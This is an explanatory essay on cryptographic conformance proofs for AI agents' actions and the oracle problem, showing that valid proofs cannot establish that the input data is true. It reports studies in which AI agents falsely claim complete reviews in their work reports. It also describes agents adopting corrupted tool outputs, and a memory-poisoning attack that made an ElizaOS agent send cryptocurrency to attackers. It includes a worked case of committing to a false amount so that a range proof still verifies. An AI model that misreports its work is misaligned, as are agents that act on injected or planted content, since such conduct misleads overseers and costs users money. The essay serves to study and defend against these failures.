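# Verifying the inputs an AI agent acts on: the oracle problem for agent conformance proofs

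## What is an agent conformance proof, and what is the oracle problem?

An agent conformance proof is cryptographic evidence that an AI agent's action satisfies a stated rule, given some data about the situation. The agent, or a program working for it, attaches the proof to the action, and whoever receives the action can check the proof without looking inside the agent. The proof does not show that the data was correct. Blockchain developers encountered the same problem around 2011 and later named it the oracle problem.

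Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy spare parts, under the rule that no order may exceed what remains of the department's monthly budget. The agent is about to order pumps for 9,600 euros, and the company's accounting system reports 12,000 euros left, so the order is within the rule. The supplier's ordering system requires evidence of compliance before it accepts the order, because the company might refuse to pay for pumps that have already shipped if the agent had no authority to spend the money. The company would rather not show the supplier how much money it has left.

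Other parties besides suppliers also want such evidence about agents they do not control. An auditor may ask, a year later, whether each of several thousand orders followed the rule. A regulator may want the same assurance about a bank's agents without taking copies of customers' accounts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) considers a client who hires an agent run by another company. The client may be unable to inspect how the agent chooses, and the agent may favour its provider's products. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) deals with a developer who claims to run a safety filter on an agent but skips or misconfigures it.

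Asking an agent to report what it did is easy, but the report is often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The standard for opening a file was lenient, since a single line unique to the file was enough, and the prompts did not push the agents to conceal anything. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

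*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims by coding agents into eleven subtypes. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's initialization, but its routine discarded every SQL statement. In all of these cases a user objected and the agent conceded, so they show what false reports look like but not how common they are. None of this work concerned purchases, where the rates may be quite different. Still, a supplier cannot tell whether a report is true just by reading it.

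### The terms

The *policy* is the rule, written precisely enough for a machine to check. The *context* is the data used to evaluate it, here the order's total and the remaining budget. The agent's side is the *prover*, which produces the proof, and the supplier's system is the *verifier*, which checks it. The supplier sees the order's total but not the budget, so the budget is the *witness*, the private data that the prover supplies and the verifier does not see.

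A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. The same input always produces the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash.

A *commitment* fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot change it later. The company can hash the figure 12,000 together with a long random number and give the result to the supplier. It cannot then claim that the figure was 15,000, because it cannot find another input with the same hash. Without the random number, the supplier could discover the figure by hashing every whole amount up to a million euros and seeing which one matched.

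A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a private key signed exactly this message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, stresses that the recipient of an agent's action learns only its origin from a signature. The supplier can check that the company's agent sent the order, but not whether the order fits the budget.

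A *nonce* is a number used once. Without one, somebody who intercepted the proof for the pumps could present it again with a second, identical order. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) put a nonce and a timestamp into the public statement the proof covers, and the receiving gateway keeps a list of nonces it has already accepted. The nonce has to be part of what the prover proves, because otherwise an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

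A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For the pumps, the statement is roughly that the prover knows a number which matches the commitment and is at least 9,600. Such a proof has three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept.
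- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more, so the supplier cannot tell a budget of 9,600 euros from one of nine million.

Most deployed systems use proofs that consist of one short message, which the verifier can check much faster than it could redo the computation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Allen and colleagues also warn that people in the blockchain business often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but hide nothing. Producing a proof can be slow. They cite a benchmark in which proving the output of a neural network with about 18 million parameters took on the order of a minute, and they say that doing the same for frontier language models is several orders of magnitude out of reach. A conformance proof mostly avoids this delay because it covers the policy check, which may be a handful of comparisons, and not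 the model's reasoning. It shows that the policy holds on the context the prover supplied, regardless of where that context came from.

### From proof-carrying code to agents' actions

The idea of attaching a proof to something untrusted is older than these tools. In 1997, George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described how an operating system could safely run a program from a stranger. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. Both sides then derive from the program a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program keeps to the policy. The program's author proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The recipient checks the proof once with a small, fast program, and can then run the code repeatedly without further checks.

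The untrusted party does the hard work of finding the proof. Tampering does not help an attacker, because an altered program usually fails the check, and if it passes, it is still safe. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, a later book chapter, applied the technique to mobile agents, which are programs that travel from one computer to another.

Necula's scheme needs no cryptography or outside party, because the recipient has the code that the proof is about. The recipient can also make sure that the proof's assumptions about input hold. In Necula's main example, a routine adds up a list of numbers, and the safety proof assumes that the list is well-formed. The recipient is the host system that passes the list to the routine, so it can make sure of this itself. The pump supplier has no such control over the budget figure.

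Gabbay presents certificates for agents' actions as a cryptographic descendant of proof-carrying code. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator of the receiving system, or whoever writes the policy, fixes it as a logical formula.
2. A compiler translates the formula, together with the public details of the action, into algebraic equations.
3. The agent or a separate prover produces a short proof that some witness satisfies the equations.
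4. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise or that the compiler was free of bugs. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández add that a proof about a request does not show that the agent then executed that same request. A proof also does not show where the witness data came from.

Ciliberto and colleagues built a system in which proofs can depend on outside data. It requires a machine-checkable proof for every tool call, and a gatekeeper program, the Airlock, checks the proof before the call runs. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent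 cannot prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it. The agent then requests a rating, gets a 5, and books a different hotel that scores 8.

The ratings come from an "expert", an AI model and prompt that both parties fix when they sign the contract. Both parties agree to treat the expert's verdict as the truth, which is sensible because it settles arguments in advance. But if the model misjudges a hotel, the family can end up in an awful one even though the mechanism worked as designed and the agent proved that the booking satisfies the contract.

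### Where the oracle problem comes from

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. Each node repeats every computation, and all of them must reach the same result. A smart contract is a program that runs on such a ledger. The ethereum.org page *Oracles* explains why these programs cannot look up outside information. If a contract fetched an exchange rate from a website, nodes might get different figures and could no longer agree on the state of the ledger. Someone outside therefore has to put the fact on the ledger, and everyone who uses the contract has to trust them.

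The first proposal came from Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, who in 2011 started a wiki page, *Contract*, on what Bitcoin contracts could do. In one of his examples, a man wants his grandson to inherit some money on the boy's eighteenth birthday or at the man's death, whichever comes first. A Bitcoin transaction can carry a date before which it does not take effect, so it can handle the birthday. But no node can observe the man's death, so Hearn wrote that "we must rely on an oracle", which is a server with its own signing key. The money moves only if both the grandson and the oracle sign, and the oracle signs once it finds that the man has died. If the oracle signs by mistake, every node will correctly accept the transaction even though the man is still alive.

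*From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (Caldarelli, 2023) reconstructs this history from interviews. Hearn added the oracle to the wiki on 25 July 2011 but never built one. Gavin Andresen, another early developer, called using outside data "cheating" but granted that all the really interesting contracts seemed to need it. The first working service, Reality Keys, opened in early 2014. It answered only yes-or-no questions, and at first its own team looked up the answers.

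The origin of the phrase "oracle problem" is less clear. Caldarelli (2020), in *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem*, a review excerpted on Encyclopedia.pub, traced it to a Reddit post by a user called Dalovindj from before the launch of Ethereum, the first big platform for smart contracts. In a March 2017 conference talk titled *The Oracle Problem*, Sztorc (2017) asked how to get honest reports when everyone has an incentive to lie. The incentive is real, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the losses from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 at more than 400 million dollars.

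Unlike smart contracts, AI agents can look things up and routinely do, but the verifier still faces part of the oracle problem. The supplier's system can check the arithmetic of the pump order but cannot derive the department's budget from it. In this broader sense, an *oracle* is any outside source whose answers a computation relies on and cannot work out for itself. For the pump order, the oracle is the company's accounting system, which is also the *system of record*, the database that the company treats as the authority on its budgets.

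In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers any question of a given kind in a single step. Theorists use it to study what a computer could do with such help. This oracle is right by definition, unlike an accounting system, which can be wrong. Cryptographers have a related concept, the random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns a random but consistent answer to each query. Hearn told Caldarelli that the name for the Bitcoin server probably came from the cryptographic term. Software testers also have a "test oracle problem", which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes as the difficulty of deciding whether a program's observed behaviour is correct.

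### Authentic, accurate and fresh

Data is *authentic* if it came from the named source and nobody has altered it since. It is *accurate* if it is true of the world at the time that matters. It is *fresh* if it is recent enough to rely on when the agent's action takes effect.

Writers on oracles do not always distinguish authentic data from true data. *Oracles* lists "correctness" as the first requirement for an oracle, but explains it as authenticity and integrity, meaning that the data came from the right source and was not tampered with on the way. Data can meet both conditions and still be false. Allen and colleagues are more careful. They point out that an oracle can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data, which is why authenticity is worth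 having. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) likewise notes that a cryptographic proof can rule out changes in delivery but cannot show that the data was true.

The pump order can go wrong in each of these ways. In the first case, the accounting system holds a figure of 2,000 euros, but an intruder changes it to 12,000 on its way to the prover, so the figure in the proof is not authentic. In the second, the system reports 12,000 because a clerk has forgotten to enter an invoice for 10,000. That figure is authentic but inaccurate, and a signature from the accounting system would only confirm that the system sent it. In the third, the figure of 12,000 is correct at nine o'clock, but a second agent spends 5,000 euros at five past. The figure is out of date when the pump order goes through at ten past, with only 7,000 left. In all three cases, the policy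 check passes and the supplier's system accepts the proof.

The age of data also doesn't determine whether it is accurate. A week-old balance is still accurate if nobody has spent anything, and a balance from one second ago is wrong if the clerk's invoice is still missing. A nonce stops anyone from using the same proof twice, but it doesn't make the data fresh, because a new proof with a new nonce can still use last month's balance.

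## What exactly does a valid proof establish about the context?

The supplier cannot tell from a valid proof for the pump order whether the committed number is the department's remaining budget, because the form of the proved statement lets the prover choose the private data.

### What a certificate contains

In Gabbay's design, a certificate has six parts:

- *policyID* identifies the policy, written as a logical formula, and the version of the compiler that translated it.
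- *action* is the proposed action, here the order for the pumps.
- *pub* is the public data that the receiving system needs to check this action, such as a commitment to the budget.
- *vk* identifies the approved verifier key, which the receiving system uses to check the proof.
- *paramsHash* identifies the settings of the proof system.
- *π* is the proof itself.

The proof establishes this statement:

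∃w. R(pub, w) = 0

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", *w* is the witness, and *R* stands for the equations that the compiler made from the policy and the action. In words, some private data exists for which the equations evaluate to zero.

In Gabbay's translation, 0 stands for "true" and any positive number for "false". The claim that *a* equals *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is 0 only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if each is 0. "Or" becomes multiplication. A comparison gives 0 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

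Suppose the order is for eight pumps at 1,200 euros each, and the policy requires that the total is correct and fits the remaining budget *B*. Then

R = (9,600 − 8 × 1,200)² + [9,600 ≤ B]

where the square bracket is 0 if the comparison holds and 1 if it doesn't. With a budget of 12,000 euros, *R* is 0 + 0, and the agent can prove the statement. With a budget of 2,000 euros, *R* is 0 + 1, and it cannot.

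The supplier knows the price, the quantity and the total, so the agent can't lie about those. But the supplier doesn't know *B*. The statement requires only that some *B* satisfies the equations, and the prover picks it. If *pub* held no commitment, anybody could prove the statement by picking a *B* above 9,600. A commitment narrows the choice to one number, but the company's side made the commitment and could have put any number in it.

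A certificate can be much stricter about numbers that follow from rules. Gabbay gives the example of a certificate for powers, in which the prover has to list the steps of the calculation. A list that contains only the correct result 2² = 4 fails the check, because it leaves out the step 2¹ = 2. A false result such as 2² = 5 cannot pass, because no steps lead to it. A budget, however, does not follow from the rules of arithmetic. The policy could require the prover to derive it from the department's invoices, but then the invoices would be part of the witness, and the prover could leave one out.

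### Binding the context

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández give the context its own place in the statement. Their public part contains the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, an identifier for the policy version, a nonce and a timestamp. The private part contains the agent's secret key, the random number used to make its identifier, the request, the context, and some private attributes, which might for example include the agent's spending authority. A valid proof has to meet four conditions together:

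1. *Bind principal*: the secret key and the random number produce the public identifier. Without this, one agent could use a proof made for another.
2. *Bind request*: the private request produces the public request hash. Without this, a proof made for a small order could authorize a large one.
3. *Bind context*: the private context produces the public context hash.
4. *Satisfy policy*: the policy holds for the attributes, the request and the context.

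Context binding means that a proof made for one context hash will not verify with a different one. If the agent has made a proof about a balance of 12,000 euros, that proof will fail with the hash of any other balance. This prevents anyone from substituting a different context after the proof is made, but it does not stop a prover from starting with a false balance. If the prover hashes that false balance and uses it in the policy check, it still meets all four conditions.

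The result would be different if someone other than the prover supplied the context hash. For instance, if the accounting system signed the hash, the prover would have to use the figure the accounting system put in. The relation that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define does not require the hash to come from someone other than the prover. The private attributes are even less constrained than the context because they appear only in the policy condition. No hash ties them to anything public, so the prover can use any values that the policy accepts.

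The prototype implements only part of this relation. It has 531 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof must satisfy. Producing a proof on a desktop computer took about 352 milliseconds on average, and checking one took about 309, both including the time to start the program. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández mark context binding as "open", since the prototype has no context hash and evaluates its policy on the agent's plan and private attributes alone. They suggest adding one by either padding the context to a fixed length before hashing it or using a hash function that accepts input of any length. Both methods would tie the proof to the context the prover used, so that an auditor could later hold the prover to it, but they would not show that the context was true.

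### A false amount that passes the check

For *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a gateway that lets agents exchange proofs about private numbers without sending the numbers. In the main example, a trading agent has to convince a risk agent that a client's order is worth no more than 10 million dollars without revealing the amount.

The trading agent's side commits to the amount *v*, in cents, by computing

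C = vG + rH

Here *G* and *H* are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. Anyone can do arithmetic on a commitment of this kind, called a Pedersen commitment, without opening it. The verifier can therefore compute

cap·G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

which is a commitment to the cap minus the amount. Because the verifier computes it, the prover has no chance to slip in an unrelated number. The prover then supplies a *range proof* for each commitment, which shows that the number inside lies between 0 and 2³² − 1, or about 4.29 billion. The two checks are:

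0 ≤ v < 2³²

0 ≤ cap − v < 2³²

The check on *v* rules out negative amounts, and the check on cap − *v* rules out amounts above the cap.

Gopalakrishna ran this with an order for 7.35 million dollars, which passed, and separately with an order for 12.5 million, for which the software refused to produce a proof. Now suppose that the true order is for 12.5 million, but the prover commits to 7.35 million. In cents, the cap is 1,000,000,000, and the checks come out as follows:

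| | Prover commits to the true amount | Prover commits to a false amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the real order | 1,250,000,000 | 1,250,000,000 |
| Committed amount, v | 1,250,000,000 | 735,000,000 |
| Is v in range? | Yes | Yes |
| cap − v | −250,000,000 | 265,000,000 |
| Is cap − v in range? | No | Yes |
| Result | No proof possible | The proof verifies |

With the true amount, cap − *v* is negative. Group arithmetic wraps a negative number around to a positive one with more than seventy digits, so the prover cannot show that it is below 2³². With the false amount, both numbers are in range, and the prover can produce two ordinary range proofs. The gateway accepts them, and the risk agent approves an order $2.5 million over the limit.

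The proof system has worked correctly here. The proof shows that the prover knows an amount between zero and 10 million dollars, and a random number *r*, that together produce *C*. That statement is true, and soundness protects the risk agent only against false ones. The proof has to show that the prover knows such a pair, not just that one exists, because for any commitment and any amount, some *r* fits. A pair with an amount below the cap therefore exists for every commitment, including an honest commitment to 12.5 million. Nobody can feasibly find a second pair for the same commitment, so the prover cannot switch to another amount later, but it could pick any amount at the start.

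Gopalakrishna attacked the gateway with altered proofs, valid proofs replayed for other orders, and 2,000 random forgeries, and the gateway rejected them all. But a prover that commits to a false amount doesn't need these attacks, because it can generate a valid proof as long as that amount is within the range. The gateway ties each proof to the order's reference number, but that number does not contain the amount. Gopalakrishna notes that a range proof applies to the committed value and cannot by itself show that this value equals the one in the system of record.

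The trading venue that fills the order sees its real size, so it might still detect the false amount if it also had *v* and *r* to check that size against. This check is possible because the amount is part of the action. The party that carries out the action never sees the true value of a bank balance or a client's risk score, since these are not part of it.

### A standard that does not record the context

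Smart contracts on Ethereum may soon have a common format for such proofs. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard, describes a way to prove that a secret policy permits an agent's action. It compares this to a corporate expense card, where the card network applies fraud rules to every purchase but keeps them secret so that fraudsters can't learn how to get around them. Under the draft, the policy's owner, not the agent, runs the check and produces the proof. A smart contract called the Guard verifies the proof before the action goes ahead.

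In the August 2026 version, each proof comes with a *verdict* of nine fields, all of them public:

| Field | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| agentId | The agent that wants to act |
| domainId | The organisation whose policy applies |
| policyRoot | The registry state that contains the commitment to the policy |
| actionCommitment | A hash of the exact action |
| executor | The only address that may use the verdict |
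| expiry | The time when the verdict lapses |
| nullifier | A single-use value that prevents replay |
| decision | Deny or allow |
| policyKind | Whether the policy allowed the action, a rule forbade it, no rule permitted it, or the check could not run |

The program that makes the proof must evaluate the rules "over the action preimage and the agent context". The verdict includes a hash of the action preimage, which is the full description of the action. Of the verdict's nine fields, only the agent's identifier commits to anything about the agent's context.

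The draft treats the action much more carefully than the context. The Guard must compute the action's hash itself, from the action it is about to execute, and must not accept a hash from the caller. It can do this because it has the action, but it can't do the same for the context because it has no copy of it.

Suppose a rule blocks purchases by any agent with a risk score above 70. An agent's true score is 90, but the policy owner's software reads an old score of 20 and allows the purchase. The proof still verifies. In the relation of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the context hash would at least commit to the score of 20 that the software used, but an ERC-8354 verdict does not record that score. Fatonie and colleagues let the policy owner show its rules privately to an auditor, who can check that they match the commitment from the time of the decision. The auditor would then know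 which rules applied, but could not confirm which score the software had used.

A policy owner could work around this by writing facts into the rules, because the verdict does commit to the rules. The existing prototype does something similar. According to Fatonie and colleagues in the draft's discussion thread, it proves only that an action is on a list of permitted actions, so it needs no further context. Writing facts into the rules is reasonable for a list that changes weekly, but it would be awkward for a balance that changes with every purchase, because each change would need a new registry entry.

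### How other systems treat the source of the data

Gopalakrishna compares the gateway with five other systems and asks, among other things, whether each one ties the proved value to the system of record. Four of the five do not address the question:

- Aegis proves that an agent's private data complies with a policy, although its developers simulated the proofs and did not run them.
- Distributed Sentinel can exchange proofs about private data between the programs that sit beside each agent.
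- A system for auditing agents' messages, zk-MCP, proves facts such as their format and length.
- NiyamAI proves that an AI judge ran correctly before an agent's tool call.

The remaining system, Proof of Execution, relies on a trusted recorder that signs what the agent did, rather than on zero-knowledge proofs. Gopalakrishna's own gateway has an optional extension that uses trusted hardware to identify the program that read the value. The extension has so far been tested only with simulated hardware.

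Gopalakrishna chose both the systems and the criteria, and the new gateway does well on them, so the comparison is not a neutral survey. It is also a little unfair to some of the systems, because a fact such as a message's length can be measured from the message itself, and there is no separate system of record to consult. Gopalakrishna's objection is stronger against Aegis and Distributed Sentinel, which prove statements about values the verifier can't see.

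Ciliberto and colleagues handle the context differently in their proof-carrying contracts, because the agent does not choose it. The Airlock, the gatekeeper program that checks each proof, reads the relevant data itself through the contract's tools. They call this data the *state*, which means what the tools would report at a given moment. The agent sees only a part of it, its *view*. For each tool call, it must prove roughly the following:

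for every state s: if s fits the agent's view and complies with the contract, then the call keeps the contract

This is a "for every" statement, while Gabbay's is a "there exists" statement. If the agent doesn't know a number, it must show that the call is acceptable whatever the number turns out to be, rather than pick a convenient value. The travel agency's agent therefore could not book the hotel that had no rating. The drawback is that the Airlock reads the data, so both parties have to trust it. With a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, the supplier can check the pump order without anyone outside the company seeing the budget.

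The Airlock's reading can still be wrong, and Ciliberto and colleagues are explicit about what they assume. They first prove that the state always complies with the contract, on the assumption that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as specified, and the descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do. Getting from there to a claim about the world takes two more assumptions:

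- *Fidelity*: the state remains a valid description of the world.
- *Adequacy*: if a compliant state describes the world, then the world is safe in the sense that the parties intended.

They write that a proof on its own connects a system to a model, "never the model to the world". For example, the records may show that a payment was within a family's budget but omit an extra fee that the payment service charged. Any proof based on those records would be correct, but the family would still have overspent.

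The strength of the fidelity assumption depends on what a record means. If a record means "the hotel is holding a room", fidelity fails as soon as the hotel cancels. If it means "the booking site confirmed a room at noon", the record stays true after a cancellation. But the family wants a room, not a confirmation, so the adequacy assumption now has to include that a confirmation means the family has a room. Careful wording of the records moves the assumption from fidelity to adequacy but doesn't remove it.

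### Three failures that better data would not prevent

An agent can take a bad action with a valid proof even when every number in the proof is true. This can happen with the order cap in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The policy may be badly written. Suppose the firm meant to limit each client to 10 million dollars a day but wrote the rule as a limit per order. The agent can split an order for 12.5 million into two orders for 6.25 million and prove, with true amounts, that both comply. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. They suggest that software could search for such absurd but compliant outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign. Fatonie and colleagues point out that an organisation could even commit to a policy that allows everything, and its proofs would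 still pass verification.

The program that applies the policy may be faulty. If a programmer left out the check on cap − *v*, an agent could commit to the true 12.5 million dollars and still produce a valid proof, because 1.25 billion cents is below 2³². In the discussion of ERC-8354, Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that a program that ignores its rules and always returns "allow" would produce proofs that verify just as a correct program's do. Their draft assumes, without proving it, that the program follows the policy.

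Having several people write the program independently helps, but perhaps less than it seems. One commenter in the thread argued that teams working in good faith can all make the same mistake if they read the specification the same way. Another commenter then re-examined four matching implementations from an earlier project. Two came out of the same design conversations, and one of those had the same author as a third. The only one written by an outsider was also the only one that had exposed a problem.

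Finally, the agent may execute a different action from the one it proved compliant. It could correctly prove that an order for $7.35 million complies, then send one for $12.5 million. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández attribute this to the proof being made before the agent acts. The Guard in ERC-8354 largely prevents this by recomputing the hash from the action it is about to execute. Even if the action stays the same, the situation may change between the check and the action.

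These failures can look identical from outside, because in each case a valid proof accompanies an order that breaks the firm's intended limit. But a signed amount from the order system would only stop an agent that commits to a false amount. It would not prevent failures caused by a rule the firm wrote to apply per order, a missing check in the program, or an agent that swaps the order afterwards.

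### The case for using proofs anyway

The people who propose these proofs mostly know about the gap. Their argument is that the alternatives are worse. Gopalakrishna observes that an agent today usually either sends another agent the raw data or simply asserts, in ordinary language, that it has checked the rule. Sending the data reveals more than necessary. An assertion has three weaknesses:

- Malicious text in something that the agent reads, known as a prompt injection, can make the agent claim compliance falsely.
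- Language models are not reliable at exact numerical checks, and their answers vary from one run to the next.
- An assertion does not refer to a precise rule or version, so the agent's operator can later dispute what it meant.

A proof refers to one version of one rule and to one order, and checking it gives the same answer every time.

Privacy is another reason. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the size of a client's order is personal data, and its use must be limited to what the purpose requires. A risk agent that only has to know whether an order is within the limit does not need the amount. The 2024 EU regulation on digital identity wallets also names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a statement about a person without revealing the data behind it. Proofs for simple rules take little time. In Gopalakrishna's tests, a single 32-bit range proof took 6.2 milliseconds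 to produce and one millisecond to check.

Fatonie and colleagues compare their verdicts with a service that just signs the word "allowed", which gives no evidence that anyone applied any rule. Gabbay compares certificates with logs, which help to reconstruct what an agent did but come too late to stop it. A certificate lets the receiving system refuse an action before it happens.

These are good arguments, but how much the proof adds depends on who supplies the numbers. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program next to the source of the data, so that the agent never handles the amount. A prompt injection can then make the agent write a false sentence, but it can't change the number in the proof. If the agent instead passes the amount to the proving program, the injection can change the amount, and lying to the risk agent becomes about as easy as it was without the proof.

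Even then, a commitment can help in a later audit. Gopalakrishna's gateway stores each commitment in a tamper-evident log. If the client's order turns out to have been for $12.5 million, an auditor can demand the committed amount and its random number. The prover can only reveal $7.35 million or refuse, and either would be hard to explain. An ERC-8354 verdict doesn't allow the same check on a false risk score, because it contains no commitment to the score.

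## How does wrong data reach an agent whose decision is correctly proved?

A valid proof can contain a false number because the prover lied. The number may also have been wrong already when the prover received it, often without anyone intending harm.

### Six faults

Take Gopalakrishna's order case again. The cap is 10 million dollars, and the trading agent has to prove that a client's order is within it. Suppose the client is really buying 250,000 shares at 50 dollars each, which comes to 12.5 million. Each of these faults makes the order look smaller:

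| Fault | Example | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The prover invents the data | The trading agent's side commits to $7.35 million, knowing that the order is larger | The operator, or an outsider who has taken control of the agent |
| Someone alters the data on the way | The order system sends $12.5 million, and a relay changes it to $7.35 million | An intermediary, or an outsider who has broken into one |
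| The agent misreads the data | The order system reports 12,500,000 dollars, and the agent takes the figure for cents | Nobody in particular, or an outsider who plants misleading text |
| Relevant data is missing | The order has two parts, worth $7.35 million and $5.15 million, and the agent counts only the first | The operator, an intermediary, or nobody in particular |
| The data is out of date | The order was worth $7.35 million when the agent read it, but the client has since enlarged it | Nobody in particular, or an operator who ignores the newer figure |
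| The source itself is wrong | The order system uses a share price of $29.40 and reports $7.35 million | The source, an outsider who manipulates the market price, or nobody in particular |

The conformance proof verifies in all six cases because the amount the prover commits to is always below the cap. That amount is $125,000 in the misreading case and $7.35 million in the other five.

The risk agent can't tell from the proof whether any fault occurred, or which one. Moving the proving program next to the order system, as Gopalakrishna prefers, would stop the agent from misreading the number. But if a programmer builds the wrong unit into the proving program, every order will be off by a factor of a hundred. The move also does nothing about a wrong share price or a client who enlarges the order between the check and the trade.

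### Accidents

Four of the six faults can happen without anyone meaning to cause them. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, make the case for taking such accidents as seriously as attacks. They use "integrity" broadly, to cover whether information is accurate, unaltered and consistent across systems and over time, and they divide it into four areas:

- *Input integrity* concerns the quality and authenticity of the data that enters a system.
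- *Processing integrity* means that the system turns inputs into outputs correctly.
- *Storage integrity* means that data stays correct while a system stores or transmits it.
- *Contextual integrity* means that data flows only where people would expect it to. A smart speaker that builds advertising profiles from family conversations violates it. This has little to do with the context of a policy, despite the name.

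Several of their examples are large-scale versions of the faults in the table. In 1999, NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. The numbers were authentic and accurate in their own unit. In 2003, a control-room process failed to refresh properly, and the resulting blackout affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed.

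Six of the ten failures in Schneier and Ottenheimer's closing list had no attacker. They picked the list to illustrate a point, so this count is weak evidence of how common accidents are, but it shows why defences built only against attackers fall short. They write that "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors." A conformance proof can have a similar effect, because a wrong amount with a valid proof attached looks as if somebody has checked it.

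They also point out that people sometimes notice when data looks wrong, while autonomous systems may not. A human trader might question a 125,000 dollar order from a client who usually spends millions. An AI agent might also detect the mismatch, and if it refused to go ahead, the wrong number would never reach a proof.

### Do agents notice wrong data?

Agents often accept wrong data from their tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave fourteen models three tools: a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They changed the part of each result that contained the answer. For example, a search for the German chancellor might return a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. The agents used the wrong content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with summaries and 35.5% with code.

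It is reasonable for an agent to trust a tool about things it doesn't know, so Yang and colleagues also looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. The model still adopted the tool's wrong result in 56.4% of these cases with search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code. Stronger models did somewhat better, but on a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

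Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning and even wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools.

An order's size is probably a harder case than most of these questions, because a model has no knowledge of its own to compare it with. In the study's closest test, agents answered questions about long documents using another model's report, and they adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time.

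An agent with access to the underlying records could check a tool's output against them. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with data-analysis tasks. For example, when an agent asked which store had the highest revenue, a program between the agent and its tool would attach the right amount to the wrong store. Other errors included a missing filter, a wrong unit and an outdated description of what a column meant. The source tables stayed intact. Across three agent frameworks and 118 tasks, success rates started at 92% to 99% and fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

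In one controlled test, a second attempt helped only when it reached correct data. Agents first got a wrong result, then either started over or reviewed their earlier work. With correct data the second time, 48 of 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the second result was corrupted too, both methods scored 0 out of 48. The tables were small, with at most a dozen rows in the numerical tasks, so checking was easier than it would be in a real company. The result still makes sense, because an agent that queries the order system twice will get the same wrong share price both times.

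### False memories in agents that handle cryptocurrency

Wrong data can also sit in an agent's memory for a long time before it does damage. Many agents store past conversations and later read them as part of their context. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when somebody plants false entries there.

The researchers began with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept the history of all users and platforms in one shared database. Through a chat on Discord, the researchers inserted a fabricated history into that database. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer some test currency, the agent sent it to the researchers' address. In a simpler attack, a reply on X was enough to make the agent send them a small amount of real money. Blockchain transfers cannot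 be reversed.

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to measure the problem more broadly. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, and a mix of group votes and digital collectibles. They tested four models, planting the same core text in either the agent's tool results or its memory. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

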